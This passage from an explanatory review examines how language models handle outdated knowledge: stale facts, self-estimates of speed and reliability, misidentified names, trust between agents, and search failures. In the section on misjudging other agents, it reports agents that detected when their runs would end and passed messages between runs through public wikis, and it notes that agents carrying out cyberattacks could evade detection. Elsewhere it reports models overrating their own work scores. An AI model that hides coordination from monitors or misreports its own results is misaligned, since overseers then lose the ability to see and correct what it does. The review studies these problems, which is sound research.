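An invented example shows what such a test would have to measure. Suppose users ask 1,000 questions about office holders, and 300 of the answers have changed since the cutoff. A probe set to catch 85% of the changed facts also flags 20% of the unchanged ones:

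searches = 0.85 × 300 + 0.20 × 700 = 395

The system saves 605 searches but leaves 45 changed facts unchecked. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the cost of a search and the harm an outdated answer could do, so a question about a drug dose needs a different threshold from a pub quiz question.

Drift is only one source of outdated answers. When asked who owned the computer maker Dynabook in 2020, Llama-2-7B named Toshiba, although Sharp had taken over well before the model's cutoff. That fact has not drifted, so even a perfect drift probe would not trigger a search. Across all the questions, Gemma-2-9B named a holder from the wrong period 545 times for facts that had not drifted, compared with 127 outdated answers about facts that had.

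The probe is also hard to use in practice. Fitting it requires examples of facts that changed after the cutoff, and few exist when a model is new. Running it requires the model's activations, which companies do not normally give to API customers. Deployed systems mostly rely on other ways of deciding when to search.

### When the weights hold both answers

Stale recall can also occur when the change came before the cutoff and the model has learned about it. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, call this parametric temporal conflict. For a question q with an old and a new answer, a model has such a conflict if

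p(old | q) > p(new | q), but p(new | q, date) ≫ p(old | q, date)

The model favors the old answer when the question has no date, but clearly favors the new one when the question includes a date from after the change.

How often facts appear in the training corpus could explain why outdated answers sound as confident as current ones. Suppose a minister served for ten years and a successor took over a year before the cutoff. A hypothetical corpus contains 1,000 passages that name the holder of the office, 50 of which mention the successor's first year.

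| Passages | Name the former minister | Name the successor | Share naming the successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Mentioning the successor's first year | 5 | 45 | 90% |

A model that matches these frequencies gives the former minister a probability of 0.9 when the question has no date, and gives the successor 0.9 when the year is added. Because its confidence is the same both times, it doesn't help in choosing between the two answers. Hossain and colleagues also suspect that older facts benefit from appearing more often in training data, but they did not count passages in any corpus.

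To look for real conflicts, the researchers collected 8,746 changes of office holder from Wikidata, dated between 2010 and 2024, covering heads of state and government, chief executives, coaches and chairs. For each of four base models, they kept only the changes for which the model could produce the newer name when given a date, meaning that it gave the name an average probability of about 5% or more per token. They then compared the probabilities of the older and newer names.

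The table shows how many conflicts they found and how often the newer name moved ahead when the plain question came with either a short date prefix or an instruction to answer with the current, most up-to-date fact.

| Model | Conflicts | Share of changes kept | Corrected by date prefix | Corrected by instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 101 | 4.1% | 61% | 42% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 248 | 7.1% | 78% | 28% |
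| Mistral-7B | 481 | 8.5% | 79% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 596 | 10.3% | 81% | 19% |

Asking for the current answer worked much less well than giving a date. This fits the invented example, since an old article also calls the minister of its day "current". A year narrows the choice to passages from the right period.

The method itself accounts for part of the date prefix's success. A case counted as a conflict only if the model had already favored the newer name when the question began with "As of" and a date. The 61% to 81% therefore measure how often a second way of giving the date also worked. The researchers also chose a date within the newer holder's term. A user who doesn't know about the change could not do this deliberately, and today's date would work only if that holder is still in office.

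Conflicts also explain only a small part of the models' preference for old answers. All four models gave the older name the higher score in 53% to 54% of all changes. For Llama-3.1-8B, the 596 conflicts make up about 13% of those cases. In the remaining cases, the newer name was too unlikely to pass the filter, or the date did not put it clearly ahead. The models may never have learned many of these newer names.

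In every model, conflicts were most frequent for heads of state. The changes that caused conflicts differed between models, and only six caused one in all four. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B had 193 conflicts in common, while the two Qwen models shared 38. Hossain and colleagues cautiously take this to mean that how recent the training data is matters more than the model family. But the Qwen models had far fewer conflicts overall. In both pairs, the shared conflicts make up roughly 40% of the conflicts in the model with fewer, so the comparison gives little support to that interpretation.

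Hossain and colleagues also tried to detect conflicts automatically, with a probe that read the activations for the plain question. Its AUROC was only 0.47 to 0.66. When they used the probe to decide which answers to correct by altering the activations, the system fixed just 3% to 8% of the conflicts, compared with 32% to 54% when they gave the system the locations of the conflicts. The drift probe scored much better, but the scores are not directly comparable because it detected a different kind of problem. The conflict probe also lacked a clue that may have helped the drift probe, because the plain questions contained no year.

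All of these results compare the probabilities of two given names. When the base models wrote freely, they often continued with a definition or other text that was not a name, and no intervention reliably produced the newer holder, so evidence from full answers has to come from assistants. In *ViAdminShift*, most of the models that knew of Vietnam's reform still placed old addresses in the old province, and adding a date often corrected them. An answer that names only the old province gives the user no sign that it is wrong. Nakshatri and colleagues found a related pattern, in which models wrote an outdated answer but picked the current one from a list.

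Putting the date in the question is therefore an easy precaution, but it works only if the weights contain the newer answer. The question about Pennsylvania's governor included the year 2024, and Llama-2-7B still named Wolf.

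## Outdated beliefs about what AI systems can do, the model itself included

Adding a date rarely helps when the question is about the model itself, because the weights usually lack the current answer. The developer finishes collecting the pre-training text before the model exists, so the text contains none of the model's reviews, benchmark scores or user complaints. It also contains little or nothing about systems that other companies release at about the same time. As a result, most of what a model learns about AI from pre-training describes its predecessors.

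### How the picture forms

Post-training can add a few facts, such as the model's name and developer, but it can hardly add a tested account of what the finished model can do, because the developer can't run those tests until training ends. Schmid and McDonald (2026), in *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills*, write that Google DeepMind's models "don't know about themselves when they're trained". Training data also covers the last months before a cutoff thinly, which makes a model's picture of AI systems even more outdated. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, for example, the AI systems it knew well were at least eight months old.

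Old claims about AI are easy to mistake for permanent ones. Suppose a 2023 tutorial warns that language models lose track of any program longer than a few hundred lines, but the sentence doesn't mention a date. A model that repeats the warning in 2026, when it is no longer true, is giving outdated information, just as it would be if it named a former governor as the current one.

A model could also overestimate what AI systems can do, because training text includes advertisements, bold forecasts and fiction about machines that outperform everyone. Learning from such mixed text explains why a model's beliefs about AI can be wrong, but only measurement can show whether they are too high or too low.

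### The missing direct test

The evidence on this subject is indirect. There seems to be no published test that asks models, without search, what current AI systems can do or how well they score on named benchmarks, and then compares the answers with the facts.

In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), GPT-5.5 predicted a model's score on a benchmark from the scores of five similar models. It often succeeded when the prompt included the real names of the models and benchmarks, and the paper attributes this advantage to what GPT-5.5 had memorized about them from its training data. Its weights therefore contain usable information about how good particular systems are. But that information covers only systems in that data, and the five examples gave GPT-5.5 a reference point that a user's plain question would not.

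In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), models predicted benchmark results from a description of the test. They had trouble with exact scores but gave useful signals about which benchmarks were harder, even for results published after their cutoffs. This doesn't show whether a model's picture of AI is up to date, because a model can know which of two benchmarks is harder and still misjudge how well current systems do on both.

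A proper test could ask for the best score that any AI system had reached by a date after the forecaster's cutoff, and record the direction of each error:

bias = average of (forecast score − actual score)

If outdated text makes models underrate AI, their forecasts should be too low on average, and by more for later dates. The average size of the errors would not show this, because it treats a forecast 20 points too low the same as one 20 points too high.

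In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025), 28 models played a game in which the equilibrium choice is 0 and a lower number implies that the player expects more rational opponents. Twenty-one models varied their choice by opponent, and all of these chose lower numbers against AI than against humans, with a median difference of 20 points. Most went slightly lower still against models like themselves. This counts against the idea that models underrate AI in general. However, the study covers only logical play in a simple game, and old text already portrays machines as coldly logical.

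*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that models gave much the same answer to a question on which people disagree considerably. According to the paper, this answer is unlikely to be an independent judgment. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, stated higher risks, which might mean that their picture of what AI can do is more accurate. But a risk estimate also depends on many beliefs unrelated to what AI can do.

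### Estimates of working time

The most detailed evidence is about how long models expect their own work to take. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, gave four models 68 short tasks, such as writing a program, finding a bug or summarizing a text. Each model estimated how many seconds it would need, then did the task. The table shows the median ratio of estimated to actual time, and the correlation between the two across tasks (1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship).

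| Model | Estimate divided by actual time | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.11 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 3.60 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | −0.06 |

The study's summary says that estimates were 4 to 7 times too long, but this is true only of the two OpenAI models. The two small open models usually underestimated the time, and their estimates had no significant relationship to the actual times.

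Garikaparthi also asked which of two tasks would take longer. In 11 of the pairs, the task that looked harder was quicker. For example, a caching program labeled hard took 9.4 seconds, while a logic puzzle labeled medium took 10.1. GPT-5 chose correctly in only two of these pairs, so it was apparently judging time by difficulty. The sample is small and the differences in time are slight, but random guessing would rarely get so few right.

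Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, tested newer models on longer work. They used three agents, each a model with software that lets it run commands and use other tools. The agents forecast how many minutes they would need for each of 222 tasks in coding, computer use and research, and did the tasks in separate sessions with no time limit.

| Agent | Forecasts that were too high | Median forecast | Median actual time | Average overestimate | Typical miss |
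|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 15 min | 6 min | about 3× | 3.8× |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 15 min | 10 min | 1.4× | 2.9× |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 63% | 15 min | 13 min | 1.3× | 2.6× |

The last two columns differ because errors in opposite directions cancel in the average overestimate but not in the typical miss. If one forecast is twice the actual time and another is half of it, the average overestimate is 1× and the typical miss is 2×.

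Fable 5.1 looks the most accurate at forecasting its own speed, but this may be partly because it works more slowly. All three agents had the same median forecast, and Fable's actual times were closest to it. An earlier experiment by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko shows how working slowly can make forecasts more accurate. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both forecast around an hour and a half for most of the programs they had to rebuild. Opus 4.8 took 85 minutes on average, so its forecasts were about right, while GPT-5.5 took only 17.5 minutes, which made its forecasts about four times too high.

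In the main study, forecasts rose roughly in proportion to the actual times, so the agents were not just repeating one number. Garikaparthi's 68 short tasks took 90 seconds at most, while many AgentTime tasks took several minutes or longer, so the two studies do not show that newer models have largely solved the problem.

### Whose working time the model estimates

When asked how long it would need for a task, a model that has read many accounts of people's work might give the time a person would need. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested this in about 4,100 separate sessions with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They asked how long a task would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional", changing only those words in the question.

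Fable's estimates were about four times as long for the human as for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. These differences are much larger than the effect of wording, since replacing "complete" with "finish" changed the estimates by only about 10%. For a rewrite of LuaJIT, a fast implementation of the programming language Lua, Fable estimated 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 for the human, or one working day and about two years of full-time work.

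The models therefore don't apply human working times to themselves unchanged. For Sol, the two ratios can be combined into a rough estimate of how far it departs from the human figure:

human estimate / actual time = (human estimate / own forecast) × (own forecast / actual time) ≈ 3 × 3 = 9

If both ratios held for the same tasks, Sol's estimates of how long a human would take would be nine times its own actual working time. Its forecasts for itself, at three times the actual time, would be halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale. The ratios come from different sets of sessions, so this only illustrates what a partial correction looks like.

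The correction also depended on task length. Both models estimated that they would be roughly ten times as fast as a person on long tasks, but no faster on short ones. This fits Garikaparthi's results, in which GPT-5 and GPT-4o gave human-scale time estimates for tasks that took them seconds. On OSWorld, a set of tasks performed on a computer desktop, both models predicted that a human expert would do better than an agent.

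The models also gave different explanations depending on who was doing the work. They occasionally named the person who had first written the program when the worker was human, but when the worker was the model itself, they listed technical steps and never mentioned being AI agents. Both models estimated that they would be slightly faster than "a frontier AI agent", so what they had learned about such agents was close to their picture of themselves.

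### Overrated reliability

In most measurements, models overestimate how often they will succeed. If they judged themselves by weaker predecessors, they should underestimate it. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to estimate their probability of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks before attempting it. Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved, though most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't. Overconfidence fell steadily from weaker to stronger Claude models, but the OpenAI and Meta models showed no such trend.

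In another experiment, the researchers offered models a series of nine work contracts. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if it solved the task and lost $1 if it failed. With a success probability of p, the expected profit is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 1 = 2p − 1

so accepting pays only if p is above 0.5. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them. Accepting everything would therefore earn nothing on average, whereas a model with perfect knowledge of its abilities would earn 50 cents per contract offered.

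The models could see the results of their earlier contracts, but all of them still predicted success more than half the time on the ninth contract. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior and roughly broke even. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. Its predictions improved much less than its decisions, so it had mainly become more cautious. All the models chose roughly rationally given their own estimates, so the losses came from estimates that were too high.

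Working on a task didn't reliably reduce models' overconfidence either. On longer programming jobs, all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, out of ten models, became substantially less so. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a similar result from a different study. The study's lead author, Cash, said that chatbots tended, if anything, to become more overconfident, even when they had done poorly. The data covered two years of successive model versions, so one faulty release can't explain the result.

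Barkan and colleagues tested models as recent as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning turned off for the Python tasks and the contracts. Results for later models are less uniform. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their scores by 20 percentage points on average after rebuilding a program. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated its work, sometimes giving itself a score in the mid-90s when the real one was below 50%.

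Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its work, typically by more than 10 points. It gave itself 86% for two programs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%. But both it and Sol overestimated their work on the source code of the programming language PHP, guessing about 70% when the real scores were 7% and 14.5%.

### What outdated text can and cannot explain

Outdated descriptions of AI are a poor explanation for overconfidence, since they should lower a model's expectations. They may still have some effect, but a stronger influence could be hiding it. For example, post-training might reward confident answers, and people rarely publish their failed attempts. The low scores Opus 5 gave itself would fit an outdated picture of AI, but they would also fit training that encourages modesty, and results from one model on one benchmark are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

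When a model estimates how long it will take to do a task, the text that misleads it is mostly about people. A programmer still needs about as long to write a caching program as before the cutoff, but that figure does not apply to the model. The model's idea of how much faster AI is than a person can go out of date, because the model learns this from text about slower or less capable systems.

Garikaparthi offers a different explanation, that models have no clock. A model can learn from text how long people take, and a prompt can supply the current time, but the model cannot observe how fast it is running or how long it has spent on an answer. The same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-center chip, 8 through an API and 20 on a consumer graphics card. Some providers also offer one model at several speeds. Even a model that had learned its speed during training would be wrong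 once the provider changed the hardware.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found support for this when they asked agents how long a finished task had taken. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07 when it could see the session's timestamps and other time cues, and by a factor of 5.38 when it couldn't. The agents had been reading the time from their records rather than sensing how long they had worked.

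Most forecasts are too high, probably because a model without a clock relies on its training text, where most descriptions of working time are about people. The lack of a clock alone wouldn't explain this, since a model with no information about its speed could produce estimates that are too low as easily as too high. The two small open models did underestimate, as did GPT-4o in a separate experiment by Garikaparthi on longer jobs with several steps, where its estimate afterwards was 30 seconds for tasks that had lasted ten minutes.

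A developer could separate these causes by telling a model its generation speed and then asking for a forecast. If the overestimates disappeared, missing information about speed would be the main cause. If they remained, the model would probably also be misjudging how much work the task takes. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko propose studying whether knowing its speed improves an agent's estimates, but have not yet done so.

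A model can therefore underrate its speed and overrate its reliability at the same time, and the two errors can partly hide each other. Suppose an agent needs 6 minutes per attempt and succeeds half the time, but expects to need 15 minutes and to succeed 80% of the time. If it can recognize a failure and keeps trying, the expected time to a working result is the time per attempt divided by the success rate:

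- actual: 6 / 0.5 = 12 minutes
- forecast: 15 / 0.8 = 18.75 minutes

The forecast time per attempt is 2.5 times too long, but the forecast for the whole job is only about 1.6 times too long, so a schedule based on it would work reasonably well. The errors do not offset each other if the agent mistakes a failed attempt for a success and stops, which is the more likely outcome for an agent that gives its failures scores in the mid-90s.

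### Newer models and old names

Models also have outdated beliefs about which systems exist. Gemini 3 Pro tends to treat newer models as hypothetical, and OpenAI's GPT-5 has made a similar mistake about itself. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave each of ten models a text and a list of all ten, and asked which one had written it. GPT-5 ruled itself out, reasoning that "OpenAI's gpt-5 isn't released yet, so that's not real."

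The ten models named the right author in only 10% to 11% of cases, about the rate expected from random guessing. But for the longer texts, 97.7% of their guesses named GPT or Claude models, which had written 40% of those texts. In their reasoning, models often called these families advanced and associated them with good writing. They could usually recognize the names of other families, though most knew little about the Chinese model GLM.

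This looks like the effect of an outdated reputation. A model trained on text from a period when GPT and Claude dominated the discussion would credit them with good work, whoever produced it. But the same bias could arise if those names simply appear most often in the training data, or if a developer trained its model on GPT's output. Bai and colleagues could not test these possibilities. They also did not ask how capable each model was, so their results are only indirect evidence of what models believe about each other's abilities.

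A language model's outdated belief about which models exist can stop the code it writes from working. A program that uses a language model has to specify it by an exact identifier, which the model's developer retires when it withdraws the model. The program also needs a library, a package of ready-made code for contacting the service, and libraries change too. Conffab's talk summary describes how Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 Flash kept writing code with identifiers that no longer worked and a library that Google had replaced, so the code failed the first time developers ran it. Nguyen (2026), in *Improve coding agents’ performance with Gemini API Docs*, attributes outdated code for Google's service to the training cutoff.

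Older model identifiers appear in far more public programs than one released just before the cutoff, so a language model that completes code from memory tends to use an older one. If the developer has retired that identifier, the program at least produces an error. If it still works, the program runs on an older and perhaps weaker model, and the user may never notice.

Google's tests suggest that most of these failures come from missing information rather than a lack of ability. The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini API Agent Skill patches the knowledge gap* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview succeeded on 28.2% of 117 coding tasks from memory. With a package of current instructions, model names and sample code, it succeeded on 96.6%, or 80 more tasks. The figures come from Google, which made both the model and the package, and they cover outdated libraries as well as outdated model names.

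In conversation, a system prompt that lists newer models, like the one Anthropic gives Claude Opus 4.7, can correct a model's belief that they don't exist. An agent that has to choose among those models also needs to know what each one does well, which it can't learn from their names alone.

### Models that give another model's name

Some models even get their own names wrong. *Some models don’t identify with their official name* describes a test in which 102 models answered questions such as "Who are you?" in English and Chinese, with no system prompt. Either 36 or 38 of them (the post gives both numbers) claimed to be a different model at least once. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale did so in 77% of its answers and Kimi K2.5 in 39%. Alibaba's Qwen3 Coder Flash identified itself as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave its own name in English but sometimes called itself ChatGPT or DeepSeek in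 Chinese.

Outdated knowledge could lead a model to call itself ChatGPT. Early on, ChatGPT was almost the only assistant of its kind described in the training text, so a model that had learned to act as an assistant would take that name. A commenter on the post mentions an older version of this effect, in which some models trained on text from before 2022 claimed to be Siri or Alexa when their example conversations gave them no name.

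A model can also pick up another model's name if its developer trains it on that model's answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Kimi's developer Moonshot AI, and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 accounts. That could explain why Kimi K2.5 calls itself Claude even though its training text describes many assistants. A competitor's accusation is not proof, but *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) noted that companies that denied reusing other models had not presented substantial evidence either.

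The name a model gives when it misidentifies itself is a clue to the cause. A model with outdated knowledge should name the assistant that was best known when its training text ended, whereas a model that learned from one particular system should name that system fairly consistently, even if it was not the best known. Claude's answers in Chinese fit neither pattern neatly. They may reflect how much Chinese text by and about DeepSeek was online, in which case the imitation was unintended.

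In either case, a wrong name is weak evidence that a model is wrong about its abilities, but it can still mislead a user. Someone who believes that Qwen3 Coder Flash is Claude 3.5 Sonnet may look up Claude's test results and expect the wrong strengths and weaknesses.

### Trust in other agents

Agents increasingly divide work among themselves, so an agent's beliefs about other systems can affect what it delegates and what it checks. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested these decisions in 324 invented scenarios. In each one, a model made three decisions in a row, such as whether to rely on a partner, pay for a check or do the work itself. The rules stated each partner's chances of success and the costs, so the researchers could calculate the best choice exactly.

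GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice 99.0% of the time, and the other six models between 80.9% and 93.2%. Their most common mistake in one group of scenarios was unnecessary checking. In 32 scenarios where the best choice was not to test either partner, Gemini 3.8 Flash paid for a test in 26 and Claude Sonnet 5 in 29. In one case, a test that cost 0.30 reduced the expected loss by only 0.046. More than half of these tests had no value, because no result could have changed the next decision.

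Some models that bought tests also missed chances to learn without one. In 15 scenarios, a slightly more expensive way of dividing the work would have shown which partner was reliable. In one of them, using a single adviser cost 1.860 at first and using two cost 1.837, but only using a single adviser showed who had been right. Over all three decisions, starting with one adviser cost 8.681 and starting with two cost 9.282. Sol chose the informative option in all 15 scenarios, Sonnet 5 in one and Claude Haiku 4.5 in none.

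Models responded to what their partners had done. In 36 pairs of scenarios that differed only in the evidence or in how it arose, Sonnet 5 was always right about whether to change its choice. But it picked the best option in both scenarios for only 86.1% of the pairs. For example, when the best response to a partner's failure was a contract that paid for good results, it bought a more expensive guarantee.

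In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) left agents to discover their partners' abilities. An agent delegated 50 arithmetic questions one at a time, choosing between two partners for each. One partner was right 60% of the time and the other 50%, and the agent could see the results so far. GPT-4, GPT-5 and a small Qwen model usually settled on one partner within the first few rounds and stayed with it, and in many of the 30 runs that partner was the less accurate one.

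Even a careful agent would sometimes have chosen wrongly, because after 25 questions to each partner, the worse one would have been ahead by chance in about a fifth of runs. The more serious failure is that the agents stopped collecting evidence. Choi and colleagues improved results with an algorithm that adds a bonus to the score of partners the agent has rarely tried. In their larger experiments, just telling agents to explore often worked worse than choosing partners at random.

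### Whether experience corrects an outdated belief

The partners in both studies had no names or reputations, so neither study shows what happens when experience contradicts an agent's belief about a real system. Chu and Huang cite Sun and colleagues, who found that language models acting as judges trusted the same text more when it was labeled as human-written than when it was labeled as AI-written. A belief about AI in general can therefore influence trust.

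A simple model shows how much experience it could take to overcome such a belief. An agent can treat what it has read as if it were a number of past tasks, and then add the results it observes:

estimated success rate = (prior successes + observed successes) / (prior tasks + observed tasks)

Suppose old text has left an agent expecting a partner to succeed 30% of the time, as confidently as if it had seen the partner succeed at 6 of 20 tasks. If the partner then completes ten tasks in a row, the estimate rises to 16/30, or 53%. If the partner's real success rate is 90%, the estimate will reach 80% only after about 100 tasks. If the agent's initial belief had the weight of only two tasks, the estimate would reach 80% after about ten.

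None of this helps if a low initial estimate of the partner keeps the agent from ever delegating to it, because the agent then never makes the observations that would correct the estimate. The early commitment that Choi and colleagues found would have the same effect on an agent whose first impression came from its training text.

The contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues is the closest available evidence on whether observing AI performance overrides a model's existing beliefs about it, although the experiment concerns models' beliefs about their own abilities. Experience made some models less overconfident but did not eliminate overconfidence in any of them.

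### The cost of misjudging another agent

Whether an agent should check a partner's work depends on how likely the partner is to be right. If p is that probability, L the loss from an undetected mistake and c the cost of a check that finds every mistake, then checking pays when

(1 − p) × L > c

Suppose a mistake loses 100 points and a check loses 5. The agent should check any partner that is right less than 95% of the time. The table compares two wrong beliefs.

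| Partner's real success rate | Rate the agent assumes | What the agent does | Average cost per task | Cost with a correct belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 80% | Checks | 5 | 2 |
| 80% | 98% | Does not check | 20 | 5 |

Underrating the partner wastes 3 per task and overrating it wastes 15. With these numbers, an agent that is unsure should check the partner's work. This can change if checking takes a lot of effort or mistakes do little harm, and checking everything can waste more than delegation saves. An agent that underrates others may also keep work that a partner would do better, especially if it overrates itself.

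Defending against another agent involves a similar trade-off. Suppose a successful attack would cost $1,000 and a defense that prevents it costs $50. An agent that puts the chance of success at 1%, because the systems it has read about were poor attackers, expects to lose $10 and leaves the defense off. If the real chance is 20%, the expected loss is $200. If the agent instead mistook a 1% chance for 20%, it would spend $50 to prevent an expected loss of $10, and might also block legitimate requests.

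An outdated defender may also fail to look for the right kind of behavior. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite a public investigation of agents thought to come from internal OpenAI runs. The agents used an outside signal to find out when their runs would end and shared information with other runs through public wikis. A monitoring model whose training text describes only isolated chatbots has little reason to check a wiki for messages between agents.

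An AI agent carrying out a cyberattack can also misjudge its abilities. Barkan and colleagues point out that a failed step can lead to detection, so an agent that can predict its failures is more dangerous than one that can't. Overconfidence currently gives defenders some protection, but it was already declining across the Claude models the researchers tested.

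## Looking things up: when search corrects an outdated model and when it fails

The usual remedy for outdated weights is retrieval, which puts search results or passages from a database into the context window before the model answers. Retrieval requires six steps to work. The model, or the software around it, must detect that the answer may have changed and write a suitable query. The search engine must rank a current page near the top. The model must then read the page's dates correctly, resolve any contradiction between the page and its weights, and use the result in its answer. If each step succeeded 95% of the time, independently of the others, all six would succeed about 74% of the time (0.95⁶).

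### Noticing that the answer may have changed

On January 3, 2026, the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in a military raid. Shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern time, Wired asked four AI services why this had happened: the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, along with Perplexity, a search service that advertises real-time answers. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes the test at length. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and blamed the confusion on sensational headlines and social media misinformation. Perplexity replied that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025" and also suggested misinformation. The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, notes that Claude and Gemini did not make this mistake, and that accurate news reports were already online.

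Wired called the wrong answers expected behavior because the version of ChatGPT it used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024. The Columbia Journalism Review disagreed in *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). When Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question two days later, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that the earlier answers were wrong because ChatGPT hadn't searched.

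That conclusion is convincing, but one retest can't show why the decision whether to search changed. Marcus got a correct answer only a couple of hours after Wired's test and suspected that OpenAI had already patched the problem. The many articles and questions about the raid may also have made a search more likely, or the decision may vary at random. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have had to ask the question many times on the first morning.

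Services do not search for every question because searching takes time and computing power. According to CJR, automated routing systems determine when to search based on a question's wording and context, and the companies do not disclose how. A Perplexity spokesperson told Wired that the company's system had flagged the question about Maduro as "likely fraud" and therefore used less computing power on it.

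When a routing system relies on the model's own knowledge, the more unexpected an event is, the less likely an outdated model is to look it up. A question about last night's football score obviously needs a search. But to a model whose knowledge ends in 2024, a question about why the United States captured Maduro seems to have a false premise that can be corrected from memory. A safer rule would be to search whenever a user mentions a major event that the model doesn't recognize. The drift probe described earlier could also trigger a search.

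### Knowing when to look again

An agent also has to notice when something it looked up earlier has gone out of date. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* with TicToc, a set of 1,864 conversations covering 76 situations, from stock trading to archival records. In each conversation, the agent has already used a tool to get information, and the user then asks a question that this information might answer. The researchers made three versions of every conversation, varying the time that passed before the last question. At least five people judged whether the agent should use the tool again or answer directly, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases in which the judges clearly preferred one option.

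They scored each model by averaging its success on the two kinds of cases:

alignment = ½ × (share of "look again" cases where the agent looks again + share of "answer directly" cases where it answers directly)

An agent that always looks again, or never does, scores 50%. Without timestamps on the messages, the best of 18 models scored just over 55%. With timestamps, none scored above 65%. Adding timestamps made most models use tools more often, even in cases where the judges thought it unnecessary.

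To decide well, an agent needs to know how fast the information changes as well as how much time has passed. If changes come at random, on average once every T minutes, then after t minutes

probability of a change = 1 − e^(−t/T)

Suppose ten minutes have passed. If the availability of a hotel room changes every two hours on average, the probability of a change is about 8%. For a share price that changes every few seconds, it is almost 100%, and for a regulation that changes every five years, it is practically zero. The agent can get the elapsed time, t, from a timestamp, but it has to estimate the average time between changes, T, from general knowledge.

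Many of the models apparently did not use the timestamps. The Qwen3 models mentioned one in fewer than 4% of their reasoning traces, and turning reasoning on hardly improved their scores. Agents also used tools more often in longer conversations, so they may have judged the age of information by the number of messages. A general reminder to consider the time elapsed had little or no effect. A prompt with detailed rules and examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably, but few other models. Further training on the judges' preferences produced large gains, though the researchers tried this only on open models with at most 8 billion weights.

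The benchmark measures agreement with people, who could not know whether the information had changed. The models it tested also date from 2025 or earlier, but it shows that an agent can have the time in its context and fail to act on it, much as models in the earlier tests could repeat the current year without changing their verb tenses.

### Writing the query

When a model searches, it writes the query using the same outdated knowledge that made the search necessary. Suppose a user asks in November 2026 which AI model is best at translating contracts. A model whose training data ends in early 2025 might search for "GPT-4o vs Claude 3.5 Sonnet legal translation 2025". The search engine then returns comparisons from early 2025. These pages match each other and what the model learned in training, so nothing prompts it to search again. The user gets an outdated recommendation with working links,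 which may be more convincing than one without links. A query that names no products and includes the current month could turn up newer models.

Nobody appears to have counted how often models put an old year or product name in a query. The closest evidence comes from legal research, where the right answer depends on the law in force at a particular time. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026) reports that ordinary search agents were biased toward the period around their training cutoff. The researchers trained an agent, LegalSearch-R1, by rewarding the outcome of its searches, without teaching it directly how to write queries. It wrote 502 queries with an explicit time reference on one set of questions and 537 on another. The other agents, with the same underlying model and system prompt, wrote between 97 and 227.

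LegalSearch-R1 also scored 57.7% to 80.3% higher on the study's measure of temporal consistency. The training may have improved other habits, so the gain can't all be attributed to putting dates in queries, and a query can contain the wrong date. But all the agents started from the same model, so the others could probably have put dates in their queries but rarely did.

### Ranking old and new pages

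An outdated page can match a query as well as a current one, so search systems often favor recent pages, but this fails when the user needs an old version. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested models on questions about statutes and found that web search improved many answers. On questions about the law before an amendment, however, models with search did much better for recent periods than for older ones, probably because the search engine returned the current statute. The paper calls its overall evidence for a bias toward recent versions mixed, and recommends a collection of dated statutes from which software selects the version in force at the relevant time.

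Favoring recent documents also depends on correct dates. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, gave a ranking program one current document and two outdated ones for each question in medicine and law. When the program ranked by recency as well as relevance, the share of correct answers overturned by the outdated documents fell by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. The gain was small when the documents had no dates, and wrong dates could push an outdated document to the top. A website that puts today's date on every page could make the ranking worse.

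### Outdated documents that override correct answers

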